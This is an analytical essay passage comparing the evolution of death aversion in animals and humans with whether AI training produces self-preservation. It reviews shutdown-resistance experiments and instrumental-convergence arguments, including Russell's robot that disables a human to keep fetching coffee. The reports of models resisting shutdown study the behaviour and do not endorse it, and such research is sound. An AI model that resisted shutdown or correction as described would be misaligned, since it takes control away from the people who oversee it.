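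Richard Klein and his colleagues repeated a classic experiment from 1994 in a project called Many Labs 4. Their final analysis included 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version, but neither approach reproduced the effect. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the plan required, and that the effect appeared when they excluded those laboratories and analysed only the ones that had followed the advice. Julia Haaf and her colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and found that most of the results counted against the effect.

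These failures count against the claim that a brief reminder of death makes people defend their culture. They don't show that people are indifferent to death, and Buss's objections would still apply if the effect were real.

### When a reasoner can see death as an escape

Intelligence seems to be an incomplete substitute for inherited aversions. In *The lure of death*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2018) argues that it also creates a danger that simpler animals don't face. In his account, humans at some point came to understand that death ends a person's mental as well as bodily presence. Someone in great physical or mental pain could then conclude that death would end the pain.

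The argument depends on the difference between an aversion to pain and an aversion to death. Pain protects an animal that can't think about death, because the animal can relieve it only by resting, fleeing or letting a wound heal. Pain is a less reliable guide for an animal that understands death and wants only to be free of pain, because that animal has a way to stop the signal without protecting its body, as the switch on Brand's devices did.

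Humphrey's Sapiens essay *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?* acknowledges that knowing they will die gives many people a further reason to stay alive, because they fear oblivion. Humphrey also notes that young people who die by suicide would probably have recovered from their distress and gone on to make a success of their lives. So the reasoning he describes behind suicide tends to rest on the mistaken assumption that present suffering will last.

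Suppose an agent has *n* steps left to live, and we add a constant *c* to its reward at every step. Its total reward rises by *nc*. If *n* is the same whatever the agent does, every plan gains equally and its choices don't change. Brian Tomasik makes this point about artificial agents with fixed lifespans, in a passage that *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes. But if the agent can affect how long it lives, a positive *c* adds more to plans that keep it alive longer, so it acts as a built-in preference for staying alive. For the same reason, the proof that AIXI never jumps off the cliff depends on the assumption that its rewards aren't negative.

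An inherited enjoyment of ordinary moments, such as warmth, company or the taste of food, could play the role of *c*. It wouldn't require a concept of death, so genes could supply it more easily than a fear of death. But it would have to last through periods of misery, when a person needs it most.

Humphrey's argument explains why intelligent creatures would benefit from an extra attachment to life, but it isn't evidence that natural selection gave them one. In *The Lure of Death*, Humphrey (2017) even held that humans have no natural immunity to the idea of suicide. Soper, who developed a related theory, notes that Humphrey expects our defences to be mainly cultural, such as religious and moral prohibitions. If Humphrey is right, intelligence made a built-in aversion to death more useful, but people learned to protect one another without it.

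Soper's "pain–brain" theory gives evolution a larger role. According to *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, pain gives people a motive for suicide and intelligence lets them conceive of it, so selection should have produced defences against it in almost everyone. The paper proposes that some symptoms of mental illness are such defences. This is hard to test, because a defence that appears whenever the risk is high looks much like a cause of the risk. Chatterjee and Rai (2021) complain in *Choosing Death Over Survival*, a review of evolutionary theories of suicide, that researchers have concentrated on why the behaviour might have evolved and said much less about how the underlying mechanisms work.

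Evidence from the past can't settle the matter either. Humphrey supposes that the modern idea of death spread about 100,000 years ago, along with language and symbolic thought, and he wonders whether suicide contributed to some of the population crashes in human prehistory. He accepts that we can't expect fossil evidence of how common suicide was. Researchers can study how children's attachment to life changes as they come to understand death, but children learn so much else in the same years that a link would be hard to interpret.

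### Varki's argument about denial

The physician Ajit Varki thinks that knowledge of death created the opposite problem, too much fear. In *Did Human Reality Denial Breach the Evolutionary Psychological Barrier of Mortality Salience?*, Varki (2019) develops an idea of the geneticist Danny Brower, who asked why elephants, dolphins, apes and crows haven't evolved minds like ours in tens of millions of years. Varki and Brower think something repeatedly stopped these animals.

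Varki assumes that animals already have inherited reactions to the risk of death. In his account, a few individuals in an intelligent species then become able to understand other minds fully. When a companion dies, they realise that a mind like their own has gone for good, and that the same will happen to them. Their existing fear of danger turns into a constant dread. They protect themselves even when that means having fewer young, so the new ability dies out with them.

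The bird with a crow near her nest shows how too much fear could have this effect. She should attack, since attacking gains her 0.5 of a chick on average and loses her 0.2. If dread made her treat her own death as three times as bad for her fitness as it was, the loss would seem like 0.6, and she would abandon the chick.

Varki proposes that humans escaped this trap because the same people also developed a second trait, a tendency to deny unpleasant facts. Denial alone would also have been harmful, because it leads people to take reckless risks. Together, the two traits let people understand one another without being overwhelmed by the thought of death. He sees traces of denial in people's excessive optimism, their neglect of medical advice and the widespread belief in an afterlife.

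This doesn't quite support the claim that intelligence makes a built-in aversion to death more necessary. Humphrey's reasoner needs a stronger attachment to life, whereas Varki's needs protection from an attachment that has become too strong. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. On both arguments, motives that suited an animal without a concept of death may serve it badly once it has one.

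The coincidence Varki needs would be rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that each trait depended on one gene variant and that one person in 10,000 carried it. By chance, one person in 100 million would carry both. In a population of 10,000, the upper end of the range Varki gives for the ancestors of modern humans, such a person would appear about once in 10,000 generations. If each variant worked in a single copy and the two were passed on independently, only a quarter of that person's children with a partner who had neither variant would inherit both.

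A gradual process would avoid this problem. A slightly better understanding of death might cause slight anxiety, which a little more optimism could offset, and understanding and optimism could increase together. Varki considers this objection and asks why it would then have happened in only one species. He gives the same reply to the objection that the sex drive would have overcome the fear. But many traits have evolved only once. Elephants are the only living animals with trunks like theirs, and we don't conclude from this that a hidden barrier stopped other species from evolving them.

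Varki acknowledges that no experiment can falsify his theory at present, but points out that it fits many known facts and that none clearly contradicts it. This is less convincing than it sounds, because he applies the theory to depression, meditation, climate policy and the delay between the first modern humans and the first symbolic art. A theory that can accommodate so much makes few predictions that could turn out wrong. He also counts its compatibility with terror management theory in its favour, but this support is weaker now that the best-known terror management experiment has failed to replicate.

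Research on animals could still weaken both arguments, because Humphrey and Varki assume that only humans fully understand death. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think that many species may be able to learn that what happened to a companion who met a leopard could happen to anyone who meets one. If researchers showed that some animal understood its own mortality, felt no special need to deny it and bred as well as its neighbours, that would be strong evidence against Varki's barrier. Nobody yet knows how to show that an animal that can't talk understands its own mortality.

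## Which of these reasons apply to trained AI systems

A language model can talk about mortality because it learned from text by people who knew they would die, but it did not evolve under threat from predators. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI systems have no need of a survival instinct. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped our ancestors survive, and it also gave them the goal of surviving. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

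An intelligent system does not necessarily want to live. But evolution gave animals aversions to danger for particular reasons, and training, which also shapes behaviour, might produce similar aversions for similar reasons. Whether it does depends on how developers train the system.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, developers show the model text written mostly by people, and it gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each piece of a word). If it gives the actual next word a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 2.3 when *p* is 10 per cent and 0.7 when *p* is 50 per cent. A procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, then adjusts them all a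 little. It repeats this over trillions of words.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a program, and receives a reward if it succeeds. Each attempt is called an *episode*. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the choices in well-rewarded episodes more likely.

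*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares gradient descent to natural selection because gradient descent strengthens patterns of parameters that reduce error and weakens the others. The comparison is useful but leaves out an important difference in the role of survival. A rabbit's genes reach the next generation only if the rabbit, or a relative that shares them, lives long enough to breed. A pattern of parameters persists if it reduces error or earns reward, which may have nothing to do with survival.

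### Three events that could count as death

When an animal dies, its activity, its learning and its chance to reproduce all end together. For a language model, they can end separately.

The end of an episode stops one attempt at a task or, once the model is in use, one conversation. The parameters remain, and the next episode can start a moment later. Replacement happens partially at every training step, which changes the parameters slightly, and completely when a developer deletes an old model in favour of a newer one. Shutdown stops a system in use, perhaps halfway through a job. An operator can usually restart it from the same parameters, though it may have lost its record of the job.

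None of these is clearly equivalent to a rabbit's death. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how a model's choices depend on what it has learned to call "I". They trained five versions of each of five publicly available models, one for each meaning of "I", using 1,200 short dialogues per meaning. One version learned that it was its parameters and would end when no copy of them existed. The others learned that they were the running process, the whole family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The dialogues did not say whether ending would be bad.

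Hao and Ho then gave the models written proposals to approve or reject. Some would permanently eliminate only one thing, such as the model's parameters or its goal. Others would shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to a substitute that could do it equally well.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Rise in rejecting proposals to end that thing | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
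|---|---|---|---|
| Its parameters | 45 points | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Its family of models | 27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 84% | 13% |
| (Model before this training) | – | 47% | 58% |

Model versions that identified with their parameters objected to losing them, but usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would continue. Versions that identified with the running process rejected shutdown whether or not a copy would continue. So we need to specify which event counts as death before asking whether a model is averse to it.

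All the answers were choices in imaginary situations, and no model could act on them. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

### Learning from failed attempts

An animal learns nothing from its own death, but a language model can learn a great deal from an episode that ends badly. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each parameter θ changes by

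α(*r* − *b*) × ∂ln *p*/∂θ.

Here *r* is the episode's reward, *b* is the average reward, *p* is the probability the model gave to the choices it made, and α sets the speed of learning. The last factor describes how changing θ would affect that probability. If the average reward is 0.6 and a failed episode gets a reward of 0, then *r* − *b* is −0.6, and training makes the choices in that episode less likely.

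Suppose a program controls a simulated version of the rabbit that fed in the fox's clover. A visit to the clover gives 1 unit of food, but one time in ten the fox comes first and ends the episode. A visit to a patch of poor grass gives 0.8 units and is always safe. Over an episode of up to ten visits, a program that always chooses the clover gets an average of

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 units,

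because the fox cuts many episodes short. A program that always chooses the grass gets 8. Training on total food will therefore teach the program to avoid the clover, even without a penalty for being eaten. It may learn only a habit of choosing grass, with no dislike of anything.

Developers cannot so easily train a model on the other two events, replacement and shutdown during use. Once they replace a set of parameters, they stop training it, although they may apply the lesson to the next model. A shutdown during use affects what the model learns only if somebody records it and includes it in later training. If a model has an attitude to either event, that attitude probably came from something other than the model's own experience.

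### Knowledge and attitudes from human text

In Rayo and Robson's theory, inherited likes and dislikes make up for facts that an animal can't inherit. A language model needs this help much less, because it learns facts from text. It can state that hawks kill rabbits and that a program stops when someone cuts the power, and it can use these facts to pursue any goal. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect training to build in a dislike of shutdown.

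Human text contains attitudes to death, and a model has to reproduce them to predict that text well. If the hero of a story learns that he will die at dawn, the next sentence is more likely to be about escape than about something unrelated. When someone asks a model about its own shutdown, it may answer as a human character or a science fiction robot would.

In *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) thinks current models most likely show self-preserving behaviour because they picked it up from writing full of the human instinct to survive, not because they worked out that survival would serve their goals. If so, training on different text should weaken the pattern. Mao trained a model on 500 artificial texts that express acceptance of an ending, and its writing then scored higher on all five of his measures of this attitude. But the measures concern style, so they don't show whether the model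 would act differently if someone threatened to shut it down.

Heylighen makes one of the strongest recent arguments that language models have no motivation of their own to preserve themselves. He reasons that living things constantly rebuild themselves and die if the process stops, so selection gave them a drive to keep it going. A language model instead produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts. But he also argues that models absorb human values from text, and staying alive is one of the most widespread human values. He could reply that absorbed values shape what a model says about human problems without giving it a drive. That may be true of a model that only answers questions, but the distinction matters less once a model can act on what it writes.

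Several experiments show that text can affect how models treat their own continuation. Hao and Ho used dialogues to tell a model what it was and when it would end, without saying that it should mind. The model still became more likely to reject that ending. It probably learned in its earlier training that endings should be resisted, and human text is the obvious source.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained models on answers arguing that shutting the model down would lose things of value, such as unfinished work and knowledge of its users. In some versions the model described its own stake in continuing, and in others it made a similar case without one. An automated auditor then talked with the models in 36 new situations. The models trained on answers with a personal stake argued most strongly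 for their own continuation. An automated judge scored one of these conversations 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. In it, the model argued for itself but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

These experiments show that suitable text is enough to produce such behaviour, which makes the imitation hypothesis plausible. They don't show that ordinary text produces it in ordinary models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) tests models that had no special training. Ten of twelve models used more self-preserving language when the researchers extended their prompt, and most used less when a prompt constrained them. The paper concludes that the models were recombining human talk about survival. The results fit that conclusion, but a model with a real goal of surviving might also change how much it talks about survival depending on the prompt.

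Changing what a model is trained on is a better test. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained the model on explanations of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. In a test involving a threatened shutdown, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Stories evidently influence what a model does as well as what it says, but this training may have taught Claude what not to do without changing any attitude to shutdown.

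A model that learns a fear from text resembles a monkey that learns to fear snakes by watching another monkey. But the monkey is born with a tendency to find another monkey's alarm distressing, while the model starts with only the task of predicting words. The model's learned responses to shutdown might be a reflex, a role it plays when the conversation prompts it, or a lasting preference.

### Speed and costly mistakes

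Language models rarely need to react as fast as a mouse beneath a hawk. A user can usually wait several seconds for an answer, and sometimes hours for a difficult one. A model that drives a car has less time, but it needs to react quickly to traffic, not to its own shutdown. In any case, the need for speed doesn't give animals or machines a reason to dislike danger.

The need for reliability is also weaker when episodes are short. An animal's small risks of a fatal mistake add up over its life, but a model starts each episode afresh, so if it ruins one in 1,000, it still succeeds in 99.9 per cent of them. Halving its error rate would increase its average reward by only 0.05 percentage points.

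On long tasks, a model faces a problem similar to an animal's, because small risks at each step add up. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, an error at any step ends the episode, and the model gets a reward only for finishing. With an error rate of one in 1,000 at each step, it finishes 37 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate increases this to 61 per cent. Training on long tasks should therefore make a model far more careful about anything that could end the episode early. If shutdown can end an episode early, and the model can affect whether it happens, the model could learn to avoid shutdown too.

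### Cheap substitutes for long inferences

Of these reasons, limited planning applies best to AI. More computing power lets a model plan further, but it still can't follow every consequence of every action. Training may therefore still favour a goal that is easy to pursue over the one developers intended.

For this to happen, training has to produce a planner that pursues goals, and it might instead produce a large set of habits. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a simple model to show when a planner would be more useful. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each requiring different behaviour, and that training can do a total amount of work *P*. Building a planner that does an amount *x* of work in each situation uses up *f*(*x*) of the total. Training spreads the rest over all *N* situations, so the work done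 on each one is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a planner with *x* = 10 uses up 200. With ten kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 units of work for each kind, while habits and a planner together provide 80 + 10 = 90. With a hundred kinds, habits alone provide 10 units for each, and the combination provides 8 + 10 = 18. So the planner is worthwhile only when situations are varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications.

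If training does produce a planner, its goal may differ from the one that earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system rewarded when a lamp lights up. During training, pressing a button always lights the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. A planner whose goal is light and a planner whose goal is pressing the button will behave identically. The reward depends only on behavior, so training can't distinguish between them, just as watching a rabbit run from a shadow doesn't reveal whether it fears shadows or wants to have offspring.

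They also give a reason why training might produce the nearer goal. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid stubbing its toe without working this out. In the same way, training can do some of a planner's reasoning in advance by giving it a goal that is easy to recognise and usually leads to reward. Pressure to answer quickly would strengthen this tendency, because a simpler goal takes less time to pursue.

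This resembles the optimal reward problem, except that Singh, Sorg and their colleagues searched for the best rewards deliberately and could see which ones worked best. Training may produce such a goal without anyone knowing what it is.

But this doesn't make staying in operation a likely substitute. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a substitute goal helps only if it has a fairly stable connection with reward. For a model that learns maths, getting the checker to accept the answer is very closely tied to reward, much as food is to fitness in rabbits. Staying in operation is useful only if something could stop the model before it finishes. The argument also assumes that the planner's goal is fixed in its parameters, whereas a language model takes many of its goals from the user's instructions.

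### Adjusting parameters instead of genes

Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the DNA that guides its growth. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel" and note that gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets the parameters directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while one of the models in Hao and Ho's experiment has roughly 120 billion parameters. Training can adjust each parameter according to its own effect on the result.

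Unlike genes, gradient descent keeps adjusting a network after the network has formed a concept of shutdown. It can strengthen or weaken whatever connects that concept to the model's choices, without anyone knowing where in the network the concept is. This largely removes the difficulty that Turner raised about a genetic fear of death. A model could therefore acquire an aversion to shutdown itself, and not just to signs of it, or it could equally acquire a calm acceptance of shutdown.

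The same difference makes the intended goal easier to build in. Hubinger and colleagues argue that early humans would have needed inborn knowledge of DNA to care about spreading their genes, because nothing they could see or hear revealed that genes existed. A language model can learn from text what its developers want. Training could in principle give it that goal by connecting its choices to a description it has already learned, although the button and the lamp show how training might instead give it something close to that goal.

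### When training rewards staying in operation

All these reasons help explain how a process that rewards survival produces particular motives. Natural selection rewards survival almost automatically, because animals that die young leave few descendants. AI training rewards survival only if staying in operation affects the error or reward that gradient descent responds to.

LeCun and Zador are right that nothing selects for survival while a model is learning to predict text. The training text already contains the next word, and the model's predictions can't make its training last longer or stop sooner. The model may still learn to write convincingly about people who want to live.

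Reinforcement learning can reward staying in operation, but often doesn't. A program that gets a point for every second it remains in a game will learn to stay in play. But when a model is rewarded for a correct answer, the episode normally ends once it gives one, so continuing would earn no more reward. Some developers also subtract a little reward for each extra word to discourage long answers. This favours ending sooner, as would a negative value of the constant *c* that Tomasik considered.

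Trouble is more likely when something can interrupt an unfinished task. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing and, in one episode in a hundred, receives an instruction to stop early. It gets nothing if it stops, but if it carries on, it finishes nine times out of ten. Carrying on in those episodes therefore earns 0.9 points more on average, so training will favour it even though nobody intended this. If the developers give a full point for stopping when told, stopping becomes better by 0.1 points. If no episode contains an instruction to stop, training doesn't directly favour either response.

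A model with no such experience may still apply a lesson it learned on other tasks. According to Chin, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, suggests that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may be partly responsible for resistance to shutdown. This training rewards correct final answers, so models may learn to get around obstacles, including some instructions. An aversion to shutdown that arose this way would be a side effect of persistence. The model would treat shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, like a missing file, and would have no reason to resist it afterwards.

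### Breeders and ecosystems

Gradient descent and competition between models both shape AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but adds that developers and users also keep or discard models according to how well they perform. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition satisfies the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of successful ones into new systems. He expects the systems that succeed to be selfish and to seek power.

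Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Humans have bred dogs and cattle for thousands of years, and the animals that left the most descendants were often the docile ones. Developers likewise choose which models to build on, and can favour those that accept correction. Developers also make large changes by design and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI systems don't form separate family lines that change in small steps, the way animals typically do. Boudry and Friederich still think AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, because selection would then favour those best at staying alive.

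Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In a breeder scenario, a model's parameters spread because people copy them, whether or not the model tries to protect itself. A model that resisted replacement might be a worse product and leave fewer successors. In an ecosystem scenario, systems that avoided shutdown would leave more copies, and most of the reasons that apply to animals would apply to them.

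Current AI development is much closer to breeding than to natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, even as AI does more to design its successors. But developers, like breeders, can select for traits they don't intend, especially if they judge a model only by how many tasks it finishes.

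Even in an ecosystem scenario, selection need not favour complete selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI systems that suffer occasional disasters and may need human help to recover. Their long-run success depends on compounded growth. Suppose a selfish lineage triples in a good year but falls to a tenth of its size in a bad one, because nobody restores it. After one of each, it is at 30 per cent of its original size. A helpful lineage that only doubles in a good year, but falls to 80 per cent in a bad one because people restore it, is at 160 per cent. For this reason, selection in the model can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour. If people are too inaccurate in directing their help to the right systems, however, selection favours no helpfulness at all. It also favours helpfulness less in systems that can recover without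 people.

### What tests of current models show

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that, as recent years had shown, AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes him sceptically and compares such accounts to campfire ghost stories.

The evidence is weaker than Harari's claim suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. Only two studies concerned self-preservation. Both found some self-preservation, but the reviewers advised caution about both studies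 on all three criteria.

The first study put 16 models from several companies into invented crises in which they faced shutdown. The models sometimes acted to preserve themselves, but some explained this by their value to the organisation they worked for. In the scenario, a model could also preserve its goal only through a harmful act, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. The second study examined how models behaved when they knew training would change their values. The behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about this threat, and most of the evidence came from one family of models.

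Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation in AI as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. They conclude that the two studies can't distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler behaviour that the scenario triggers, such as playing a role or following instructions. The review includes only models released up to mid-2025, so newer models may behave differently. The reviewers also preferred influential studies, and researchers tend to pay more attention to striking results than to tests that find nothing.

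Chin reviews a slightly wider set of tests and takes a firmer view. He considers the tendency real and measurable but attributes it to the pursuit of goals, not a survival drive. He reports that rates of resistance to shutdown differed greatly between companies' models, which suggests that training choices matter. The differences also suggest that human text isn't the whole explanation, because the companies presumably train on much the same text.

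Chin also reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them that they would never run again. This is harder to explain by goals alone. If a model resisted shutdown only to finish its task, it shouldn't matter whether anyone would restart it later for other tasks. The difference could come from a lasting preference for continuing, or from imitating human writers, who treat a permanent ending as far worse than a temporary one.

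Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model values its continuation for its own sake or only as a means, since Altman (2026) points out in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* that the two kinds of agent can act much alike. He looks instead for a difference in how strongly the parts of an agent's internal state depend on one another. His method told the two kinds apart every time, but only in simple agents moving around a grid, whose goals he already knew. No one knows the goals of a large language model well enough to check whether the method works on one.

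Researchers could also adapt the test of the rabbit that knows it can have no more litters. A model that resisted shutdown only to complete a task should stop resisting once the task is done or another system is certain to finish it. If it kept resisting, researchers would still have to rule out imitation, perhaps by training otherwise identical models with and without human writing about death. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove the subject without also removing much else.

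## Can a capable reasoner derive the value of survival?

A language model that keeps working after being told to stop might be imitating people or following a habit it learned in training. It might also have worked out that it can't finish its job if it stops. Any agent with a goal could in principle make that calculation without fearing its own end, though the calculation doesn't always favour survival.

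### The calculation

Suppose a robot looks after an orchard and wants only healthy trees. We can score the orchard's future from 0 to 100. Let *G*₁ be the expected score if the robot survives and *G*₀ the expected score if it doesn't. If a precaution lowers the risk of destruction by Δ*p* and costs *C* points, the robot should take it when

Δ*p* (*G*₁ − *G*₀) > *C*.

The bird with a crow near her nest faced the same kind of choice, with chicks in place of trees.

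Now suppose the robot can either cross a flooded ditch, with a 10 per cent risk of destruction, or take a detour that loses 1 point. The orchard will reach 90 points with the robot and 20 without it. Avoiding the ditch is worth 0.1 × 70 = 7 points, so the robot should take the detour. If the owners have a spare robot that would get the orchard to 88 after the first was destroyed, avoiding the ditch is worth only 0.2 points, and the robot should cross. If the spare would get the orchard to 95, the first robot's survival slightly lowers the result, and avoiding the ditch is worth −0.5 points.

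A second robot wants healthy trees but also wants to avoid destruction as an end in itself, and it counts being destroyed as a loss of 50 points. For this robot, a 10 per cent risk of destruction is always worse by a further 5 points.

| Orchard's score without the robot | Value of avoiding the ditch, if the robot wants only healthy trees | Value if it also has a terminal aversion |
|---|---|---|
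| 20 | 7 | 12 |
| 88 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The second robot takes the detour every time, because its aversion doesn't depend on what happens to the trees. The first robot's motive disappears when the orchard no longer needs it. Even the −0.5 depends on the spare starting work only if the first robot is destroyed. If the first robot could hand the orchard over to the spare, the trees would reach 95 either way, and it would have no reason to prefer the ditch.

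Researchers have tried something like the last row of the table on language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, the resistance disappeared. A model that cared only about the work should respond this way, unlike one with a strong terminal aversion to shutdown. But the explanation also made it clearer what the user wanted, so the models may just have been following instructions.

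To derive the value of its own survival, an agent needs goals that extend into the future. A robot that cared only about watering one tree in the next minute would lose nothing if it were gone an hour later. The agent also needs a model of the world that includes its own end. If its model covers trees and weather but assumes that somebody will always do the watering, it will estimate *G*₁ and *G*₀ to be equal. It has to plan as far as the harvest, or estimate well how the harvest depends on what happens now. And its estimates of the risk and of both scores have to be accurate enough for it to reach the right answer.

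### The robot that fetches coffee

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a wide range of goals would lead to this calculation. His example was a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off even though nobody programmed it to. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's list also includes acquiring resources, improving oneself and protecting one's goals from change.

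In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. He argued that agents that don't value survival in itself would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, value it "to some degree" as a means to their goals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument more bluntly in reply to LeCun, who had said that robots would have no drive for self-preservation because nobody would build one in. Russell said in a Vanity Fair interview that if you tell a machine to fetch the coffee, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay alive whatever its goal.

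LeCun and Russell argued about this again in 2019, in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a small decision problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot presses the button because doing so raises the chance of coffee from 99 to 100 per cent.

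Zador objected that people might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2 per cent risk that somebody would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 98 per cent, and it should leave the button alone. Russell answered that he had described only what was best in his own example. The example refuted the claim that self-preservation has to be built in, but his remark about any goal whatsoever was too strong.

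LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is right for a task with a clear end, and corresponds to the row of the table where survival is worth nothing. But an orchard always needs looking after, so the reason to survive could last for years for a robot tending one.

He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, citing solitary animals such as orangutans, which don't try to dominate others. But an orangutan may never have worked out what it could gain by dominating others, or may have little to gain. In an agent that does work this out, the strength of an instrumental motive depends on how much is at stake. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue more convincingly that an AI system might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it, much as a state can seek power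 without wiping out its rivals.

### If we know nothing about the agent's goals

Russell's robot has a goal that requires it to act. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we should expect of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we know nothing about what she wants.

Gallow first distinguishes two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that something would be useful to have, and that it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. In the orchard calculation, the time and the chance of failure belong in *C*.

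Gallow then imagines picking Sia's desires at random. Each way the world might turn out, *W*, gets a number *D*(*W*) for how well it satisfies her. He makes three assumptions about these numbers. First, *D*(*W*) has the same expected value, μ, for every world. Second, it is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below μ by that amount. Third, we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Sia is rational and picks the act with the highest expected satisfaction.

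So for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. For every set of desires that favours one act, there is an equally probable mirror-image set that favours the other by the same amount. In the orchard example, if we know nothing about the robot's goal, scores of 90 with the robot and 20 without it are no more likely than the reverse. For example, a robot that wanted the orchard to run wild might achieve its goal better if it were switched off.

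Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival. He does find that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her desires as they are in many decisions, and to choose acts that give her more choices later.

The last of these does not always favor survival, even though the dead make no choices. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for at most three rounds. She has four possible plans, and only one starts with the safe option. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably start by risking her life.

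Whether survival is favoured depends on what else Sia can do if she survives, so the even odds don't apply to every choice between life and death. Suppose death leads to one outcome, while survival lets her choose among three others. If our uncertainty is the same for all four, there is a one in four chance that she likes death best, so she will choose survival three times in four. The odds between death and any one of the other outcomes are still even, as in Gallow's result for pairs of acts. Survival is favoured because it leaves her more choices, which fits the tendency he describes.

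*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence without assuming that an agent's desires for different worlds are independent. Independence is an odd assumption, because an agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips probably also likes one with 1,001. Tarsney assumes only that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values shuffled among those outcomes, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

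He then supposes that an agent that survives could, by doing nothing, produce the same result as if it had died. Surviving therefore lets it reach the outcome its death would have led to, as well as others. For example, an agent's death might lead to outcome 1, while survival lets it choose among outcomes 1, 2 and 3. If there are no ties, outcome 1 is best one time in three, and the agent then doesn't mind whether it survives. In the other two-thirds of cases it prefers survival. If it settles indifference by tossing a coin, it chooses survival five times in six.

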